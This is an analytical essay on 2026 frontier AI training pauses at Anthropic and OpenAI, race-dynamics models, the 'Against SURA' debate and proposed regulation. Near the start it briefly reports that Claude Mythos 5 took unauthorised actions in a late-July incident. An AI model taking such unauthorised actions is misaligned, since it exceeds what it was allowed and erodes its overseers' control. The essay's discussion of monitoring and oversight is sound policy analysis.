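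*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause when OpenAI announced its pause that month. But about two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traced the pause to two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. If "several weeks" is accurate, the pause had probably begun before Anthropic's reported comment. The comment may have been about a broader halt, but outsiders could easily have concluded that Anthropic was training as usual.

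In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic reported that it had also delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could use to run a copy.

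In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic treated the threshold for automated AI research as already met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* describes this as a reassessment of where future models might lead, with no sign that Anthropic had built a system that could improve itself unaided. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that Anthropic had activated part of its scaling policy by 19 November. It also reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had criticised the company for racing toward self-improving AI.

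Reaching a new threshold without the matching safeguards would have required a pause under Anthropic's 2023 pledge, but version 3.4 instead required the planned monitoring, testing and outside review. The appendix probably added no duty to delay, because OpenAI and Google were too close for Anthropic to claim a clear lead, and strong evidence that every competitor had contained its risks would have been hard to find.

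On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced further steps, which he called "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that research continued on a smaller scale and that Anthropic also delayed full internal use of an advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring (*US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*). The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

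Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). UA.News describes this more narrowly as postponing the launch of some models while Anthropic improved its tools for detecting misuse. According to Qatar Day's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training to Strengthen Safety Measures* (2026), Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the measures and that the training delay could run past January if the safety work went slowly.

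Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. If each new model normally came 90 days after the last, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 104 days and slow development by about 13%. The slowdown would be smaller if other useful work continued during the wait.

None of these measures restored the 2023 pledge. Anthropic can end them when it chooses, and it has not promised to stop again if it reaches a dangerous capability without adequate safeguards.

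### What the slowdowns cost

OpenAI's new monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. If those models used 30% of a company's computing, its total needs would rise by 6%. These figures measure the burden of compliance, not how much ground a company would lose to competitors. Help Net Security reports that the tighter security caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", but OpenAI does not seem to have put a dollar figure on them.

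There is little sign that OpenAI lost customers because of the August pause. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan. However, OpenAI had already built Astra, so the effect of lost training time would show up in later products.

Scarce computing power might also reduce the competitive penalty. If every developer is short of chips, rivals can't serve all the customers a slower company gives up, which lowers *G* in the earlier invented industry. This effect would weaken as more data centres opened.

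PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's acceleration. Google, however, was limiting the first release of its new Gemini 4 Argon to people working in cyber defence when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI therefore lost less ground than it would have if Google had offered its best model to everyone that week.

Anthropic gave investors reasons to expect a larger penalty. It warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to competitors without similar constraints, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk'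 to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Its sales therefore depend on frequent new models and on very large customers who can leave. But companies tend to list every risk in a prospectus that might later lead to a lawsuit, so the warning isn't a forecast.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, up 45% on the previous quarter, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the company kept growing at that rate and a six-week delay to one model pushed all its growth back by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.7 billion lower in a quarter that would have brought in $16.8 billion. This rough estimate is probably too high, because existing models would keep attracting customers and research continued during the delay. The competitive penalty would be smaller still, because part of the loss would occur even if every rival waited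 too.

Anthropic also has to pay for much of its computing power whether or not it is training a model, as cotton mills had to pay rent whether or not they ran at night. One arrangement, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Six weeks would cost about $4.3 billion. But chips are easier to reassign than looms, and Anthropic could use them to serve customers or run safety tests.

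The delay may matter more for the race in capability than for immediate sales. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail the leading closed models by about four months. If the developers of downloadable models kept the same pace, a six-week delay in release would erase about a third of that lead. Starting training six weeks late might delay release by less than six weeks if Anthropic used the time to prepare a better training run.

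Anthropic's revenue figures can't yet be used to measure the competitive effect of its summer pause. Growth slowed from 145% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, which included at least part of the pause, but pausing the training of unreleased models shouldn't affect sales of existing ones so quickly. Thezvi blamed several disappointing models, problems with data retention, and the strength of Astra. He also thought Anthropic had struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, whose pause was more conspicuous.

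Share prices are no more helpful, because OpenAI had no listed shares in 2026 and Anthropic's began trading on 19 November, after it had disclosed the first pre-training delay. Anthropic still raised $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering, so investors evidently did not regard a delay of about a month as ruinous. Amodei announced the longer delay 11 days after the listing, together with several other measures, so any change in the share price would be hard to attribute to the delay alone.

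Amodei claims that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the critic Nathan Calvin listed actions he thought counted against the company, including the weakened scaling policy and heavy spending on automated AI research. Amodei replied with actions in its favor, such as delaying the Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China, but neither list includes an estimate of what a company would lose by pausing.

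Amodei also describes a recruiting benefit that could offset some of the cost. He says many recruits chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and that rivals became interested in those practices after candidates told them this. The benefit would work like the safety premium in the earlier model, except that skilled employees, rather than customers, would reward the strict firm. Amodei has a strong motive to believe his account, but a rival could check it against its own records of candidates who turned it down.

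The 14-day wait roughly indicates how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone. Amodei wants a law requiring every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's wait is roughly a sixth to a quarter as long as the one he would impose on all of them. Some of the difference may be caution about an untested procedure, and it is easier for a company to propose a law than to obey one. Thezvi had read the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not pace its development alone, which is consistent with accepting short delays but leaving longer ones to a rule that applies to every developer.

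### Whether anyone can check a delay

A sceptic could object that outsiders can't verify a delayed start date, because only Anthropic knows when it had really planned to begin training. It announced the move from November to January on the last day of November, and the training run may not have been ready to start that month. Anthropic also expected the last of its SpaceXAI computing capacity to arrive in December, which might have made January a convenient time to start anyway. There is no evidence that this was the reason, but a rival deciding whether to slow down in response couldn't rule it out.

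The number of delays is uncertain. The prospectus described a postponement of more than a month, and Amodei later announced one of at least six weeks. The second could have extended the first, included it or applied to a different training run. The stated purposes also differ. The prospectus emphasised theft of the weights, while Amodei also wanted time to improve the model's behaviour.

Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has paused AI training, so a pause is much more like a promise about factory hours than a load line, which anyone can see on a ship's hull. A withheld release is slightly easier to observe because customers can see that the model isn't on sale, but they can't see whether it was ready or whether the company has been using it internally to build the next one.

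These doubts don't mean the delays were fake. Companies can face lawsuits for false statements in a prospectus, and an invented delay would require many employees to keep quiet. OpenAI had also advertised an October date for GPT-6.1 Astra before withdrawing it, so outsiders already knew the plan.

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who are supposed to have access similar to an employee's. If they could inspect training schedules and computing records from before an announcement, they could tell rivals whether a start date had moved. They could also check the 14-day wait by comparing the date a model finished training with the first record of its work on a successor.

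## Whether one AI developer should slow down first

A company's slowdown might do no good, even if outside evaluators could confirm it, if less careful companies then set the pace of AI development, as Anthropic feared when it dropped its pledge. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had already modeled this risk mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

### A race in which caution costs speed

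*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends the model, in which several teams race to build an AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works without a disaster.

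A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe. If *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. The second team can overtake by setting its safety level slightly more than Δ below the leader's. Its expected payoff is then about *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader can't be any safer than that without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity (*e*) of 0.5, the leader sets its safety at 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

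The table gives the average chance of disaster when *e* is 1 and the teams' capabilities are spread evenly over a range. When the range is narrow, a team can easily make up for lower capability by cutting safety, but capability matters more as the range widens.

| Teams | Capabilities from 0 to 1, teams know nothing | Capabilities from 0 to 1, teams know everything | Capabilities from 0 to 4, teams know nothing | Capabilities from 0 to 4, teams know everything |
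|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| Five | 80% | 83% | 20% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the leader's margin over the next team shrinks. With two fully informed teams and the narrow range, halving the enmity between them, *e*, cuts the risk from 67% to 42%. Both teams would still gain from an agreement to be fully safe, which would raise their average payoff from about 0.44 to 0.75.

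Surprisingly, knowledge increases the danger. A team that knows it is slightly behind can tell whether a small cut in safety would win the race, which it couldn't do if it didn't know even its own capability. This complicates the case for embedded evaluators, who could help rivals trust one another by reporting how careful a company is, but could make them hurry by reporting how close its next model is. Secrecy is also harmful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder, and that racing would hinder the United States and China from cooperating on safety research.

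### What happens when the leader stops racing

In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, all teams choose their safety levels at the same time, so it doesn't cover a company that visibly goes first. But the order is easy to change. With two teams and the numbers used above, a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader wins with a safety level of 0.2 and gets a payoff of 0.2 if both race. If the leader instead commits to full safety and its rival can see this, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.9, so it has no reason to take a bigger risk. The chance of disaster falls from 80% to about 10%. The leader loses the race but gets a payoff of 0.45, more than twice what it gets by winning when both race.

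A third team can reverse this result. If it is 0.05 behind the second, those two race each other once the leader drops out, and the winner's safety level is only 0.1. The chance of disaster rises to 90% and the former leader gets 0.05. In this model, slowing down alone therefore helps if the company left in front can slow down too without losing its lead, but does harm if that company has a close rival. The second case looks more like the AI industry in 2026, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic close together and Chinese developers not far behind.

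Later models treat the race as a series of steps instead of a single choice. In *To regulate or not* (2019), developers that skip precautions complete the steps faster and avoid the cost of safety, but risk a disaster that harms only them. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) extends this kind of race to networks in which each developer competes with particular rivals.

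Which game the developers are in depends partly on the risk of disaster. If the final prize is 100 and we ignore any smaller earnings along the way, two careful teams can expect 50 each. A team that cuts corners against a careful rival gets the whole 100 unless it causes a disaster, so it can expect more than 50 if the risk is below 50%. Above 50%, each team prefers to be careful as long as its rival is. But if the rival cuts corners and a slower team gets nothing, the careful team may as well cut corners too. Developers that think the risk is modest are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, while those that think it is very high are in an assurance game.

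*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that it is in a developer's or country's interest to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental task a person can. People who favour racing assume that racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The paper argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning and underestimate the risks, and that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If the paper is right, a company or country that slows down may be acting in its own interest.

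People seem to respond to rivals in this way, at least in a laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and a fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, which appetite for risk alone could not explain. The paper recommends reducing competitive pressure as well as individual risk-taking. Volunteers playing for small stakes are only a rough guide to how a company with investors and a board would behave, but the finding gives reason to doubt that careful managers at one company would be enough to keep its development safe.

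### The argument over "Against SURA"

In the autumn of 2026, writers who mostly agreed that advanced AI could kill everyone argued about what a careful developer should do about it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, started the argument with a post called *Against SURA*, his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". As Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him, he uses it for the view that companies worried about AI safety must stop regardless of what their rivals do, their worried employees must quit, and a worried country must ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if others carry on.

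Alexander supports a pause that binds everyone. His Astral Codex Ten post *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, from that March, is a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a verifiable agreement between the United States and China while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause nobody has proposed. Alexander calls a global pause Plan A but thinks it will probably fail. The world's safety would then depend on Plan C, in which the most careful companies build a lead and use it to make their AI safe. Plan C is much less likely to work if those companies have already stopped or their most worried employees have left.

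*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a later reply in which Alexander said his first choice was a global pause and his second was a pause that the safety-minded companies work out among themselves. If both fail, he would not press the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He compared pressing for that to asking Ukraine to give up, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

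In one of Pace's contrasting comparisons, Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. The two sets of comparisons differ in where the danger comes from. A Ukrainian soldier's work makes Ukraine safer, but a careful company building a dangerous AI adds to the danger it wants to prevent. Alexander's comparisons work best if the company's care makes its AI much less dangerous than a rival's.

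Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, argued that Alexander had attacked an extreme version of the idea. In Irving's version, one leading company announces that it has stopped all its large training runs, and perhaps its smaller experiments in making AI more capable. Employees who did that work move to safety research or products. The company starts training again if its pause doesn't lead others to pause.

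A company can define this kind of pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors first. Irving expects the definition to become stricter and more widely usable as other companies and governments get involved.

Irving also doubts that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if their rivals do than to pause alone. The promise requires nothing of a company until others join, but unlike a company that simply stops, it would first have to judge from ambiguous evidence what its rivals were doing and how they would respond. Irving thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. British ministers had similar trouble deciding whether France and Germany would really apply the hours convention.

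Irving's pause would also give some evidence about whether developers are in an assurance game, where enough rivals might follow, or a prisoner's dilemma, where they would carry on and wait for the company to resume. The company would lose only the time it spent paused. The evidence might be hard to interpret, however. A rival could announce a pause because of its own security problem, or refuse because it thought the trial was too short to take seriously.

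Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the practical differences between the two sides are smaller than they look. He agrees with Alexander that people should support a global pause while preparing for it to fail, and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he thinks reasonable calls for a company to stop would probably help even Plan C. He also denies that most people in the AI safety community hold the extreme view. He thinks anyone building something that might kill everyone needs an exceptionally good reason to continue, and he doesn't count "someone else will do it" as one.

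In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, attacks Plan C. He describes it as a plan for the careful companies to race ahead, pause together at the critical point, make one AI as safe as they can, and release it just before the careless companies catch up. He thinks this is functionally the same as a nationalist plan to reach powerful AI before the enemy, because in both cases people who are sure of their own goodness speed up something they consider dangerous.

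Buterin borrows the term "symmetric weapon" from Alexander's older essays, where it means a weapon that works equally well for good and bad people. Violence is one, while honest argument gives some advantage to the side that is right. A race to build AI is a symmetric weapon because any company can persuade itself that it is the careful one. Buterin wants rules that would still be good if everybody followed them. Alexander replies that he also prefers bargains in which everyone gains, and that they disagree about what to do if no bargain is possible.

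### Rivals, leads and rewards

The answer depends heavily on how much the lead reduces risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% under a global pause, 10% if a careful company keeps a good lead, and 25% if it gives the lead up. Suppose also that a global pause has a 10% chance of happening if the company doesn't stop. Keeping the lead then gives an overall risk of 9.5%, and stopping would be better only if it raised the chance of a global pause above 77.5%. But if keeping the lead only reduced the risk from 25% to 23%, stopping would be better once it raised the chance of a global pause above 19%.

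These figures are invented, but people do disagree about what the real ones would be. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, Alexander estimated the overall chance of catastrophe at 25% and gave a very good version of Plan C a better than 90% chance of working. Oliver Habryka called it "extremely wild" to expect companies to solve the problem alone with a lead of six to 12 months.

Even that lead may be an overestimate. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six months to a year. A careful American company could therefore have only a few months for safety work before the next American company caught up. A joint pause by all leading American companies would leave more time, which supports Alexander's second choice, but the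 companies would have to agree on who counts as careful and when the critical point has arrived.

The evidence on how rivals respond is mixed. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval that OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators after Anthropic did. He adds that neither company has given them the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect trade secrets. Google did not visibly join the delays. According to Freedom Bunker, it released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's six-week delay. So at least one rival was willing to copy a fairly easy measure, but a delay, which is a harder step, didn't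 stop another from pressing ahead.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said he would probably support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Shapira quotes the remark, from a January 2026 interview, in *Special Report* and complains that one of DeepMind's policy staff later mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown. Hassabis's condition is even harder to meet than the ones some governments attached to the hours convention, because a single company anywhere could prevent the pause.

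It is also uncertain whether restraint earns a company anything. Amodei claims that careful practices attract recruits, but Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want a job at Anthropic may say whatever they think it wants to hear. Rivals could therefore overestimate how much applicants care. Customers are a weaker source of support. Amodei writes only that they "sometimes" react in a similar way, while OpenAI emphasised the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced its delay, according to a Bulgarian report, *Страх от загуба на контрол*, but the company made several announcements that day.

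Employees can also put pressure on a company by leaving it. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says a post by Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic with a warning about AI, reached people far outside the industry, including the singers Sheryl Crow and Maggie Rogers. This supports the claim that resignations raise awareness, but Alexander's worry remains that they remove careful people from the places where Plan C would need them.

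### Proposals to bind everyone

Most people in the dispute would prefer a rule that applies to every developer, and by December 2026 they had several proposals for one. ChinaTalk traces that autumn's argument to a late-July letter on pacing AI. Such a letter can't oblige a company to slow down, though it can show that people would welcome a common limit.

The written terms of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence went further. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces bad publicity but no legal penalty.

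OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, proposes a mechanism to connect national and international standards, with shared measurements and rules for reporting incidents. Shared measurements would help developers know what their rivals have done. The AI writer Nathan Lambert argued on ChinaTalk that nobody can measure where the frontier is. A standard that depends on the frontier would be hard to enforce without agreement on where it is.

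OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit, starting with their ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measurement is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI asked other leading developers to make the same commitment and argued that common standards would let a company be cautious without falling behind its competitors.

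Amodei published his proposals for a federal law on the same day. The law would require companies to assess a new frontier model's risks before training it, using it internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test models and audit companies, and every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. An agency would also set safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and could block a model that didn't meet them even if it posed no immediate danger. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article on a conservative site, notes that Amodei based the idea of embedded evaluators on bank supervision.

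In Congress, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, describes it as a federal version of the safety laws already passed in California and New York, which require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It adds a power to shut down AI systems in an emergency. But a single Commerce Department official would be responsible for enforcing it, and states would permanently lose the power to make their own rules on the subject, so nobody else could step in if that official wasn't interested.

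| Proposal | Whom it binds | Who checks | What happens to a developer that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies that signed, by promise only | An external auditor and a board committee | No legal penalty |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Developers that make the commitment | Shared evaluations | OpenAI can only ask it to join, unless governments adopt the limits |
| Amodei's principles | All frontier companies under US law | Agencies and licensed evaluators | The government can block training, internal use or release |
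| FRONTIER Act | Mainly very large developers | An official in the Commerce Department | Enforcement by that official, including emergency shutdown |

Of these, only Amodei's principles and the FRONTIER Act would bind a company that refused. That matters most if developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, because promises alone wouldn't last. In an assurance game, the accord might help if companies believed that the auditors would be honest and that the other signatories intended to keep their promises.

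Some critics think even Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, who said nothing in the plan would prevent AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that scientists don't know how to reliably judge whether a model will be dangerous. Regulators might then officially approve dangerous models, and the companies would continue as before. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules.

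### Chinese and open-weight developers

None of these proposals directly binds a developer in China. Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index of AI ability. Hot Air argues that a law binding only American companies would let Chinese ones catch up.

If each new American model normally takes 90 days, adding a 60-day wait would reduce the pace to 60%, and a 90-day wait would halve it. A Chinese developer that kept its old pace would then catch up in 12 to 15 months if it started six months behind, or 24 to 30 months if it started a year behind. These rough figures exaggerate the effect, since American companies could do other useful work while they waited, and Chinese developers learn partly from American models.

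Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips while seeking an agreement on safety. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three bills on chips and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Chip restrictions can slow a rival that won't accept the rule, much as the match convention cut off exports from countries that hadn't banned white phosphorus. Those countries could regain their exports by adopting the ban, but Amodei doesn't appear to be offering China its chips back in return for safer AI.

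The first Chinese response was discouraging. A Foreign Ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's September essay a "Cold War playbook", according to Hot Air. But China's safety framework also warns that AI is starting to speed up its own improvement. Because the Chinese government sees the same danger, it has some reason to negotiate, even if it rejects Amodei's terms.

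Anyone can download an open-weight model. A regulator can order a company to stop selling access to a model on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Any restriction therefore has to apply before the developer publishes the weights, and American law can't impose one on a developer in Beijing. It could forbid American firms to use Chinese open models, but according to Hot Air these can cost as little as a thirtieth as much as American ones, so many firms would resist. Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no law can both let people publish whatever open models they like and prevent catastrophic misuse. Many supporters of open models see any such restriction as an attempt to destroy those models.

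### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve regulatory capture, meaning control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, made a similar complaint about Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's summary, he argued that rules designed for companies that can afford many lawyers let the existing leaders write the rules and keep others out. He also complained that Amodei had a plan for aligning AI with human interests but none for aligning the officials who could switch it off.

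Hot Air adds that many of the outside experts who could do the checking have financial or personal ties to Anthropic and the movement around it. Its language is lurid, but conflicts of interest are a reasonable concern in a field with few qualified evaluators. The government could reduce these conflicts by training its own evaluators, as it does with bank examiners, and by barring evaluators from checking companies that fund them.

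*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture and says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". Amodei's later essay argues that the rules he supports apply wholly or mainly to frontier companies, so small ones have little to fear. He also opposes letting a federal law override stronger state laws in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they have followed the rules. These positions count against the charge, because a company trying to protect itself would usually want one weak national rule and protection from lawsuits. The earlier cotton mill example shows that a rule can hurt competitors and still protect people, so Anthropic's possible gain doesn't settle whether the law is a good idea.

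Anthropic's lobbying counts against Amodei's reply. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI wrote in a post reproduced by Common Dreams that the company had backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and limited the government's power to block models except in cases of imminent catastrophe. Hot Air published a claim that sample legislation from Anthropic would cover any model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, about 1% of what the largest models now use. California's and New York's thresholds are ten times higher. If the claim is accurate, the sample legislation would also cover companies well behind the leaders. The best evidence of Anthropic's motives will be whether it supports a bill that contains Amodei's principles and puts the company at some disadvantage.

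Sacks's side also has product liability as an alternative to new rules. It lets people harmed by a product sue its maker. ChinaTalk considers whether it could replace new rules in its discussion of Sacks's response to the September essay. Amodei wants both liability and regulation. Liability is a poor deterrent for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it went public, so if it caused $10 trillion of damage, losing everything would cover only 15% of it.

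### Where matters stood in December 2026

At the start of December, no federal law required all American developers to slow down together. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both continued to release advanced models, saying they intended to slow their work but not stop it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, before Amodei announced that the company was holding back further general releases.

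Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may help a stronger bill pass. But Sanders and Casar want a ban, Trahan and Obernolte want reporting rules and emergency powers, and Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Trump could also veto any bill, and in September he dismissed the campaign for a slowdown as a conspiracy, according to ChinaTalk. Until a bill passes, a developer that wants a longer delay than its rivals will accept has to decide whether to slow down first.
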